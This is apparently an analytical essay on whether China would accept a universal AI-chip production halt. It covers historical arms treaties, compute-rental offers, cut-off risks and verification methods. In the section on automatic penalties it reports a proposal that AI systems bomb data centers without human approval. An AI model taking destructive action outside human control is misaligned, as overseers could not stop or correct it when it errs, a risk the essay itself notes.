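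Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. This is a problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator cannot restrict only the dangerous systems unless someone can identify them before they cause harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop chip production for much the same reason, though Xue did not draw that conclusion.

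Gao advises the government but does not speak for it, and he was responding to two American chief executives. Still, he sits on a national committee and addressed the substance of a slowdown, so his remarks deserve more weight than those of the commentators in the Global Times.

### Official warnings about losing control

Other Chinese writers take the danger more seriously than Gao's slogan suggests. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had already called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

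The Qiushi essay is evidence against Scott Alexander's impression that most of China's leaders do not really believe in superintelligence. The party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so editors probably would not have printed such a warning if senior figures considered it absurd. But one essay does not commit the government to a policy, and someone who warns that something could happen may think the probability is 1% or 50%. Those figures fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold in the earlier hypothetical example.

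Fear of uncontrolled AI could also lead Beijing to favor measures other than a halt. The security minister wanted a system to manage the risks, and Gao wanted rules for systems that change their own goals. Inspections, limits on particular experiments or a training ceiling would fit both aims at least as well as a stop to chip production. Beijing could accept the warning in Qiushi and still argue that inspectors should monitor existing chips, most of which are American.

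### Would Beijing refuse a different offer?

China's hostile reply to Amodei is weak evidence of how it would answer a more generous proposal. Suppose an observer gives Beijing a 50% chance of accepting a universal halt with good compensation. A government that would refuse any such deal would almost certainly denounce a plan to widen the American lead (say, 95%), but a government that would accept one would probably denounce the plan too (say, 80%). The denunciation should then lower the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 46%.

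The calculation is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95), and the result depends on how close 0.8 is to 0.95. If a willing government would have kept quiet half the time, the estimate would fall further, to about 34%. But silence seems unlikely, because a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay and the ministry had little to gain by praising it.

The timing gave both governments another reason to avoid concessions. Trump and Xi planned to meet on September 24 and were expected to discuss AI governance. If Guo had welcomed a slowdown ten days earlier, China would have made a concession before the talks. Trump had a similar reason not to say the United States would slow down, whatever he thought of the risks.

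A universal halt would be better for China than Amodei's plan in one respect and worse in another. Amodei's plan would let American companies keep buying new chips while China's access shrank. A universal halt would stop both countries from adding chips, which on near-term forecasts would keep China's deficit from growing. But it would also require Chinese fabs to stop making AI chips, while Amodei's plan would let them continue with worse equipment than they might otherwise have. China's foreign and commerce ministries were not responding to a demand to stop making AI chips, so their replies don't show which plan Beijing would dislike more.

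The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks China's refusal would depend on the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Beijing will not sign a deal that makes it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. He accepts the central claim of the lock-in argument but adds a possibility that premise 5 leaves out, which is that Washington could try to change China's choice by making refusal worse for Beijing as well as by making acceptance more attractive.

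In the earlier example, China valued a race at 50 and a frozen disadvantage at 40. A threat that reduced the value of racing by more than 10 would therefore make the halt the better choice for China, even with no compensation and no fear of catastrophe. But the threat would have to stay credible throughout the halt, since China could restart its fabs once the pressure eased. China could also retaliate, and its commerce ministry already describes American AI policy as a bid for hegemony. A threat would work better alongside terms that did not leave China permanently second, which is how Salib would use it.

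## Earlier arms agreements that froze unequal forces

Salib thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. Other governments have accepted second place in a treaty, usually for a limited time and for something in return. In 1922 Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries renounced nuclear weapons, while five others could keep theirs.

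### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty they signed in Washington with France and Italy is the closest parallel to a universal chip halt, because it both stopped production and set a ratio. The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), bars new capital ships until November 1931, with a few exceptions. After that, each country could replace old ships within a fixed total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies.

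Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, based the ratio on the ships that already existed. In a November 1921 telegram to Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*), he described the choice as competition or "stopping where we are." He wrote that Japan's share, counting work already done on unfinished ships, was closer to 50% than 60% of the American figure. Hughes wanted the offer to look generous, but he was also giving up a good deal. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that the three powers scrapped or canceled 66 capital ships, including new American ships that would have widened the US lead.

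Unfinished ships complicated the negotiations, and unfinished chips might similarly complicate a halt to chip production. Hughes wanted to scrap the battleship Mutsu, which had joined the fleet only days earlier, but Japan insisted on keeping it. The final treaty let Japan keep the ship, but also let the United States complete two more ships and Britain build two new ones. Once the two American ships were finished, Japan's ten ships came to 57% of the US tonnage, slightly below the official ratio.

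### Why Japan asked for 70% and accepted 60%

The Japanese navy believed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50% stronger than the defender (Oh, 2025, *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*). If Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, the US fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just short of what an attack required. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as strong. The threshold is 67%, so by the navy's rule the last few percentage points decided whether Japan was safe.

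Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, also believed that Japan was entitled to 70%. On December 2, 1921, he asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could justify 60% to the Japanese public. According to Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of a 1936 meeting at which an American diplomat read out the minutes, Kato suggested that it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan would leave some of its own islands unfortified.

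The day before, Hughes had suggested that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, but that the other could then leave the whole naval agreement. He eventually accepted a version of Kato's freeze, on condition that Japan accepted the ratio and a wider Pacific settlement. Article XIX of the treaty froze bases and coastal defenses in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, but not in Hawaii.

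The American concession on Pacific bases partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet, because an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have nowhere nearby to repair its ships. If that reduced the fleet's effective strength by a tenth (an invented figure), it would fall from 1.67 to 1.5 times Japan's, the least the Japanese navy thought an attacker needed. The United States also gave up little by agreeing. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that Hughes expected Congress to refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway, and concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

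Money mattered at least as much. Japan's naval budget had risen from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending, and the country needed American loans. Kato said it was a "foregone conclusion" that Japan could not compete with the United States. President Warren Harding had told a friendly journalist that the United States would go all out if the other countries refused to agree and a race followed.

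Japan's government also worried about isolation. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that the foreign minister had told the emperor's advisers that Britain, France and the United States would stand together and that Japan must not be left alone. The government had taken the decision on the ratio away from its naval experts so it could settle the matter as part of the larger bargain. Oh gives the most weight to this wish for standing among the leading powers.

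### How the ratio became a grievance

Japan did fairly well under the treaty. Armaments fell from 47.8% of government spending in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930, and Oh cites a 1928 navy report which found that most in the navy still considered the arrangement beneficial. But a group of officers around Vice Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation to the minister) had opposed it from the start. They considered an equal navy part of Japan's sovereignty, so they saw even 70% as a concession. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how this opposition grew during the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff.

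The ratio also became tied to a grievance over immigration. In 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants, and in 1934 Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo told an American negotiator that the Japanese saw this insult reflected in their inferior naval ratio. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the complaint as a smoke screen. Oh accepts that the immigration law caused real anger but points out that Japan kept making naval agreements for years afterwards, so the law alone cannot explain why Japan later abandoned them.

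In London in 1930, the powers extended the halt on building capital ships through 1936 and limited smaller warships. Japan accepted 60% of the American figure for heavy cruisers but about 70% for auxiliary ships as a whole, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, still objected to the cruiser figure and tried to get the emperor to block the treaty.

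The Depression then discredited the politicians who had defended restraint. Officers murdered the prime minister in May 1932, and a new navy minister forced out moderate admirals. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that early in 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota Koki, told parliament he doubted that limiting navies by ratios was rational. That autumn Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. In 12 years it had gone from accepting 60% to getting about 70% on some ships to demanding parity.

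Japan followed the treaty's terms when it withdrew. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to end it, which Japan gave on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and denied any plan to build up its navy. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

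Maurer and Maurer emphasize that Japanese admirals changed their minds about what would happen without a treaty. In 1921 they expected the United States to outbuild them. By the 1930s they thought Americans had the money to do so but not the will. They were right for a few years, until Roosevelt ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match. This explanation fits well with Oh's, since politicians who had justified 60% as the best Japan could get had few arguments left once the navy believed it could do better.

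Some Americans also regretted the bargain. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, the diplomat Norman Davis complained that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in exchange for a pledge of political stability, but got extreme instability instead.

### SALT I and the American demand for equality

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a five-year Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, leaving the United States with fewer than the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

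| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each side could add submarine tubes above its starting level only by dismantling older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which left the United States with 73% as many.

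President Richard Nixon's government could accept fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union because SALT I did not limit multiple-warhead missiles or long-range bombers, and the United States led in both. A technology known as MIRV allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States was five years ahead in it, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. If every American launcher had carried three warheads and every Soviet launcher one, the United States would have had 5,130 warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,358.

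The government also expected the gap in launchers to widen without a deal. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a briefing paper, says that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 within five years, while the next American submarine could not be ready before 1978. The paper argues for the agreement, so its forecast may be too high, and it acknowledges that Moscow might not have planned to add land-based missiles. But Harpaz uses the same reasoning to argue that a freeze could suit China.

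Many senators disliked the smaller number anyway. When Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, it added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The next treaty, SALT II, set the same overall limit for both sides, but the Senate never ratified it.

Jackson's objection resembles Kato Kanji's, although the two countries had very different political systems. Each government could argue that the whole bargain was fair, but its critics could point to one unequal number that anyone could understand. A chip halt would ban new AI chips for everyone, so the treaty would not contain such a number, which might make it easier to sign. But newspapers would soon publish one, and Japanese diplomats in 1934 were already objecting to what Matsudaira called a "disguised continuance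 of the ratio system."

### India, China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member commits to negotiating in good faith toward disarmament.

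Most countries accepted a limit of zero nuclear weapons. Many had no prospect of building a bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection. The treaty also reduced the risk that their neighbors would get the bomb.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it set one rule for countries that already had nuclear weapons and another for everyone else, with no deadline for disarmament. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb two years later, so joining would have meant staying without nuclear weapons next to a hostile neighbor that could keep them. The treaty's offer of access to peaceful nuclear technology did not address that threat. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, and it has never joined.

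China also denounced the NPT at first, calling it a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly. It joined in March 1992, when it was on better terms with both powers. France had already announced that it would join, so China, like Japan in 1921, had reason to avoid isolation. It risked being the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty.

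The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required much less of China than a chip halt would. China joined as a nuclear-weapon state, with the same legal standing as the United States, and the treaty did not limit the size of its arsenal. A chip halt would stop China's production while it was far behind. In that respect, its position would be closer to that of India in 1968, which the treaty would have barred from building nuclear weapons.

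Beijing's more recent record on nuclear arms is a better guide. The United States has repeatedly tried to bring China into talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Maurer and Maurer expect no real limits on Chinese forces until China's arsenal matches the American one, a forecast that supports the buildup of US forces they favor. Still, China's refusal to freeze its nuclear arsenal while it is much smaller than America's is a bad sign for a proposal that would also freeze China's chip stock at a much smaller size.

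### What the weaker side got

The three treaties suggest four conditions under which a weaker state might accept a fixed disadvantage: it gets compensation in another area, the agreement has a set end date, it expects to do worse without a deal, and both sides can count what they are limiting. Three cases are too few to prove this, and India's is the only refusal among them.

| | Japan, 1922 | United States, 1972 | Non-nuclear members of the NPT |
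|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the stronger side's limit | 60% | 73% | Zero |
| Compensation | Freeze on Pacific bases | Freedom to add warheads and bombers | Peaceful technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament |
| Term | Until the end of 1936 | Five years | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 |
| Likely result without a deal | An arms race it could not afford | A growing Soviet lead in submarines | More countries with the bomb |
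| What the parties counted | Ships and tons | Launchers | Nuclear material |

A chip halt would start from a much larger gap than the naval treaty or SALT I. If the US lead is between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1, China would have 8% to 14% of the American stock. One proposal for an AI agreement borrows the 5:3 naval ratio, but that would give China 60% of the American level. Even France and Italy each got a third of the American tonnage in 1922. China would therefore probably want more compensation than Japan did.

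The kind of compensation matters as well as the amount. The freeze on bases made it harder for the United States to use its extra ships against Japan, but the reactors offered to India did not address its worry about Chinese bombs. If compensation has to address the weaker side's security concerns, a general trade concession would do little to reassure Beijing, while limits on what Americans could do with their extra chips might do more.

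SALT I suggests another way to compensate the side with fewer weapons, which is to leave it free to use its other strengths. In 1972 the United States had fewer launchers but better technology for using them, so it could make up for missing launchers with extra warheads. This would be difficult with chips, because China has both fewer chips and worse technology for using them. A halt would leave China free to use its strengths in electricity and manufacturing, but these would not make up for missing chips as directly.

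### The term and the alternative

The naval treaty set dates for the end of the halt, a review conference and the earliest possible exit. Neither Harpaz nor Yudkowsky and Soares offer China anything so definite. A chip halt would also need a shorter timetable. The treaty generally let a navy replace a ship after 20 years, so its ten-year halt lasted half a ship's normal life. Chips have typically been used in the largest training runs for about four years, so an equivalent halt would last about two.

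Two years might be too short for the safety research that a halt is meant to allow. The halt could be renewed, but Japan asked for more each time the powers met. A Chinese government that accepted a frozen ratio in 2027 could well likewise ask for more in 2029, especially if it had spent the halt improving its fabs by making phone chips.

The parallel with 1921 is strongest, at least on paper, in what would happen without a deal. American chip buyers have the money to outbuild China, as the US Navy could have outbuilt Japan, and near-term forecasts show the gap growing. The American threat to outbuild its rival is in one way more credible now than it was under Harding. He needed Congress to pay for his ships, and Congress was pressing him to cut spending. Companies such as Google and Microsoft buy their chips with their own money, and would keep doing so if talks failed.

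Kato Tomosaburo said openly that Japan could not win an arms race, but no Chinese official is saying the same about China. Chinese leaders seem to expect to catch up, and they may suspect, as Japanese admirals did in the 1930s, that American spending will not last. If they are wrong, they could reject a freeze that would have served them better than the race.

### Can negotiators count AI?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that treaties like these can work for AI. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it supports talks between the two governments but opposes any formal limits. It argues that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do, that outsiders cannot tell a compliant research program from one that breaks the rules, and that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage."

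R Street also uses the naval treaty as a warning. By its account, Japan withdrew and built as it liked, while the other countries had organized their navies around limits Japan no longer recognized. This is only partly fair, because Japan gave two years' notice and the treaty then ended for everyone under Article XXIII, leaving the United States free to respond. Roosevelt held back at first because he hoped to bring Japan back to negotiations.

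R Street's second example, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, is stronger. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons program. Inspectors would have a similar problem with a ban on AI research, since a few researchers with ordinary-looking computers could break it. But a chip halt depends mainly on fabs, which are much harder to hide.

The objection about tonnage is right about models, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count without knowing how capable a model trained on them will be. Tonnage did not measure fighting power either, since two fleets of the same weight could differ in guns, armor and crews. The negotiators limited some of these differences by capping each capital ship at 35,000 tons and its guns at 16 inches, and by restricting the refitting of old ships. They also had to define a ship's weight, and they chose to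 count ammunition and drinking water but not fuel. Agreeing on the definition of an H100-equivalent would take similar haggling, especially over chips with fast memory, such as the H20.

An accurate count like this can still miss what matters most. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that the limits on battleships encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers, because they had used most of their battleship allowance and hardly any of their carrier allowance. In 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. If chip numbers were frozen, effort would probably shift to better algorithms, which are much harder to count than aircraft carriers.

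A halt does have one advantage over a ratio, because it would allow no new AI chips. Inspectors at a fab would only have to decide whether a chip is an AI accelerator, not how many of one chip equal another. Designers would work around the definition of an accelerator, as Nvidia worked around American export rules. The naval treaty likewise counted a new warship as a capital ship only if it weighed over 10,000 tons or had guns over 8 inches, and the powers soon had to hold further conferences about the cruisers, destroyers and submarines they were building instead.

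The Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the 50 capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan could keep at first. Nobody can make such a list for millions of AI chips, least of all for the smuggled ones, so inspectors could confirm that the fabs had stopped much more easily than they could confirm the ratio of US to Chinese chips when they stopped.

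## Giving China use of chips held elsewhere

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the western Pacific. In a chip halt, the United States could make a comparable concession by letting China use some American-owned chips while the halt lasted, without transferring ownership.

Suppose American companies own 10 of the world's 11 units of AI chips, and China owns 1. A contract grants China the use of 2 American units. Americans then use 8 units and China uses 3, so the ratio by use falls from 10:1 to about 2.7:1. If Washington withdraws access, the ratio immediately returns to 10:1. Under Gan's square-root assumption, American research would be about 1.6 times as fast as Chinese research during the contract and 3.2 times as fast after a cut-off.

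### What Washington could offer

| Offer | What China receives | What the American side keeps | What inspectors or auditors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed rental | Computing time for its own work | The chips, and the power to switch them off | That China gets the agreed time and does no forbidden work with it |
| Access to models | Use of American models | Usually the weights | That the promised model is the one running, and that users are not copying it |
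| A share of the gains | Money, or shares in AI companies | The chips, the models and most of the profit | Company accounts |
| A joint facility | Computing time and a vote on how to use the site | Part of the ownership and a vote | All the work done there, and the building itself |

Guaranteed rental comes closest to replacing missing chips. If each unit in the example is 1 million H100-equivalents, the grant is 2 million, about twice what Chinese developers probably rent abroad already. At the 2025 rent of about $2.50 an hour for an H100, that would cost about $44 billion a year, and a halt would probably push the price up. The US government does not own these chips, so it would have to pay companies such as Google and Microsoft for computing time or force them to provide it. China could also pay the rent itself, in which case the US would be conceding guaranteed access.

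Model access would be cheaper to provide. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded users in China as of January 2025. But the best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones, so an older American model would be worth little to China unless American companies first made a large leap.

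Chinese users who reach a model over the internet also use the American chips that run it, but the company can cut them off. Nobody can take back model weights once China has them, but China has to run the model on its own 1 unit. Sharing technology could also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite a model of AI competition in which sharing narrows the gap enough to tempt the weaker country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

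China could receive a share of the economic gains as cash, tax revenue or company stock. It would keep any cash it had already received, and auditors could check the payments without seeing anyone's code. But money alone would not address Beijing's security concerns, and during a universal halt China could not spend it on newly made AI chips.

The usual model for a joint facility is CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member countries share the cost of its machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI" whose members would share the cost of a large computing cluster and possibly of new fabs. Licensed organizations in member countries could offer the facility's models at home or adapt them to local uses. The paper cites the International Space Station as a precedent, since the American and Russian space agencies both take part.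 During a production halt, a joint facility would have to use existing chips, so most would have to come from American companies.

### Few of these ideas were meant as payment for a halt

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes two of these offers, older models and a share of American growth, in a scenario where China threatens war to slow American AI development. In that scenario, inspectors mostly monitor the United States, which has about 80% of the world's AI chips, because China has too few chips to need as much monitoring.

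The paper presents its scenarios as hypothetical, not necessarily as forecasts. It covers benefit sharing in one sentence because its subject is verification. A universal halt would require more of China than that bargain does, so Beijing would probably want more than old models in return.

Most other proposals are meant to benefit countries other than China. Scher and colleagues would offer access to AI infrastructure to attract other countries to a coalition led by the United States and China. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends expanding public computing pools, such as the European Union's EuroHPC, and giving them a mandate to serve developing countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposes that European and other "bridge powers" pool their computing power to build leading models of their own. That would give countries outside the United States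 and China more independence, but it would not compensate China.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an arrangement closer to a trade. An international body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it. Governments could gain membership and access to the body's safe technology by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Accepting a chip halt could be another condition, though the paper does not propose this.

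The research group Forethought has drafted a more detailed plan for a joint project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases the project's structure on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. According to the introduction to the *Forethought series* on the idea, other members would influence a small number of decisions while the United States ran the project day to day. Even if the founders let China join, it would gain very little control on those terms.

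Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be harder than sharing with other countries, for both political and security reasons. A post on an online forum for effective altruists discusses what would persuade China to stop its own most advanced AI work. The author doubts that benefits alone would be enough, because Washington could later break its promise and leave China with little. Washington might therefore have to share power as well, for example by giving China a say in how Americans use their leading systems.

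### The cut-off problem

Dennis and colleagues list flexibility among the advantages of cloud computing, because the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access. But the possibility of withdrawal makes a promise of use worth less to China than having the chips itself. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before. This danger would be greater during a universal halt, because China could not have kept its own production going as a backup.

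Beijing has reason to doubt a long-term American promise about chips. In April 2025 Washington banned the sale of certain Nvidia processors to China, and by July it had agreed to allow the sales again, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Rental contracts for a ten-year halt would have to stay in force through at least two presidential elections.

Some American lawmakers openly want China to depend on US chips. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed tying the quality of the chips sold to China to what Chinese companies could make themselves. The committee's letter said this would "extend Chinese dependence on the U.S. hardware stack" while limiting China's most advanced AI. Renting chips would make China more dependent than buying them, because purchased chips keep working if the seller later stops selling to China.

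The risk of a cut-off could change whether China prefers a halt to a race. In the earlier example, China values a race at 50 and a permanent 10 to 1 disadvantage at 40. Suppose it values a halt with secure access to the extra 2 units at 55, and a halt in which it loses that access at only 35, because its companies have come to rely on the chips. China then prefers the halt only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 25%. If a safeguard raised the value of that second outcome from 35 to 45, China could tolerate a chance of up to 50%. These values are invented, but a safeguard could help in this way even if it did not fully replace the lost chips.

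A cut-off would also be most likely in a crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, when China would need computing power most. A ten-year contract that worked for nine peaceful years and failed in the tenth would deliver 90% of the promised time but fail as a security guarantee.

### Moving the chips out of the owner's reach

One answer is to put the shared chips where the US government could not easily switch them off or take them back. In the example, the location of the 2 units matters only if the agreement collapses, but then it matters a lot.

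| Location of the shared units | Ratio by use during the agreement | Ratio after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the United States | 8 to 3 | 10 to 1 |
| Both in a neutral country, which shuts them down | 8 to 3 | 8 to 1 |
| One in each country | 8 to 3 | 9 to 2 |
| Both in China | 8 to 3 | 8 to 3 |

Under the table's assumptions, each country can seize the chips on its territory and keep them running. Putting both units in China would therefore be nearly the same as giving them to China. But if Americans could disable them remotely, the final ratio would be 8 to 1.

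A neutral host would also have to stay neutral under pressure. The United States has already persuaded the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate with its chip controls, and it could press a host country to cut China off. China could press the host too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

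The site would also need spare chips. If 9% of chips failed each year, keeping 2 million running for five years would take about 900,000 replacements, and nobody would be making new ones during a universal halt. Washington could gradually reduce China's access by refusing to send spares, unless the host stored them from the start.

Mutual hosting is central to Plan A, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends rather than predicts. Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where each government can destroy the other's. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep working. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

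In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained that the threat is meant to make progress reversible. If the deal fails, the two governments destroy the data centers built under it and return to roughly the earlier balance. That would be a poor guarantee for China. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that in the 2040 scenario the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, a ratio of about 1.75 to 1. Of the older chips kept in safe storage, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. If both sides carried out the threat, the ratio would return to 10 to 1.

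A production halt would make mutual hosting harder still. Under Plan A, newly made chips can go to the exposed sites, but under a halt the United States would have to ship out chips it already uses. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that exposed data centers would be economic hostages. In a crisis, a government might attack first, seize the buildings, or destroy them because of a false alarm. These objections are weaker against a small shared site, since neither country would have most of its chips there.

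### Paying China early

Washington could reduce the risk to China by providing more of the computing time at the start. Granting 4 units for five years, instead of 2 units for ten, would provide the same 20 unit-years, but China would have received 12 of them by the end of the third year instead of 6. Washington would probably reject this schedule, because Americans would use 6 units and China 5 for those five years.

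China could save the results of its computing time, such as research findings and trained models, but not the time itself. If the agreement also limited training and research, China would have less worth saving. Americans might also worry about the results that China did keep. Forethought makes a similar complaint about Plan A. Even if the two countries destroyed their new data centers, China would keep the algorithms it had gained, and probably the chip technology.

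Another possibility is a cash deposit in a third country. If Washington cut access, China would receive, say, the $44 billion that a year's rental would have cost. This could discourage Washington from cutting access over an ordinary trade dispute, but not if it expected advanced AI to decide the contest with China.

### Penalties that take effect automatically

The two governments could also agree in advance to let China punish a cut-off by disabling American chips, using something like Plan A's encrypted messages. But with only its own 1 unit, China would have to disable about 7.3 of the 10 American units to restore the 8 to 3 ratio. Washington is very unlikely to give a rival that power. Disabling 2 units would still hurt American companies, but it would leave the ratio at 8 to 1.

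A penalty also works only if a government is willing to impose it. In Plan A, a Chinese government that destroyed American data centers would expect to lose its own in return, so Forethought doubts that it would attack. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually bomb the data centers without human approval when they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop the attack if the systems were wrong.

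A milder penalty would let China restart its fabs as soon as the US cut off access. China could do this on its own and would have strong reason to, but it would be slow. Even if the fabs were in working order, making 2 million H100-equivalents at the rate forecast for 2026 would take about two and a half years, including the eight months before SMIC finished its first chips.

Any automatic penalty also needs a way to settle disputes. Washington might suspend access because it believed China had used the rented chips for forbidden training, and China might deny having done so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power but including almost nothing about how the two governments would decide which uses to allow. A rental contract could name an arbitrator and require the owner to keep the chips running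 until a ruling. Like the Washington Naval Treaty, it could also require notice, which would give Chinese users time to save their work. But the United States could ignore the arbitrator if the chips were on its own soil.

### Keeping China's work private

A Chinese company that used American-held chips would have to trust the owner with its code, data and models. One technical safeguard is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's operator. Nvidia already sells this feature as "confidential computing". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. The American host would also have physical access to the chips, which makes tampering easier.

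Better privacy for China makes it harder for Americans to check what the chips are doing. Restricting the connections between chips could partly solve this. For example, inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still send out text from a finished model, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code.

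Restricted wiring would not reveal whether the model was designing a medicine or a missile. A more ambitious approach would add a secure processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the work the user had declared. According to the paper, engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Inspectors could also repeat samples of the declared work in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, but the paper calls building one "a tall order".

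### The American military worry

Americans who support tighter chip controls fear that computing power will strengthen China's armed forces. Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because its chip software had powered the Chinese military's simulations of hypersonic missiles. That case involved software, not rented computing time. Unlike a seller, a company that rents out chips can at least stop service after discovering misuse.

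Banning military work on the rented chips would not keep them from helping China's military, because China could move civilian work onto them and free its own chips for military use. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and splits it evenly between civilian and military work. If it rents 2 more units and uses them only for civilian work, it can give all of its own unit to the military. This doubles its military computing power without breaking the ban.

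To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor China's own chips as well as the rented ones. China would be more likely to agree if its inspectors could also monitor American chips. But the Pentagon would object to that, and the United States would still be able to cut off China's access to the rented chips, with China having no equivalent power.

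## Evening out the chips or their permitted uses

China could use rented chips only for as long as their owner, or the owner's government, allowed it. A more lasting remedy would change how many chips each country has, or limit how both countries may use them so that the difference matters less.

### Transferring, scrapping or making chips

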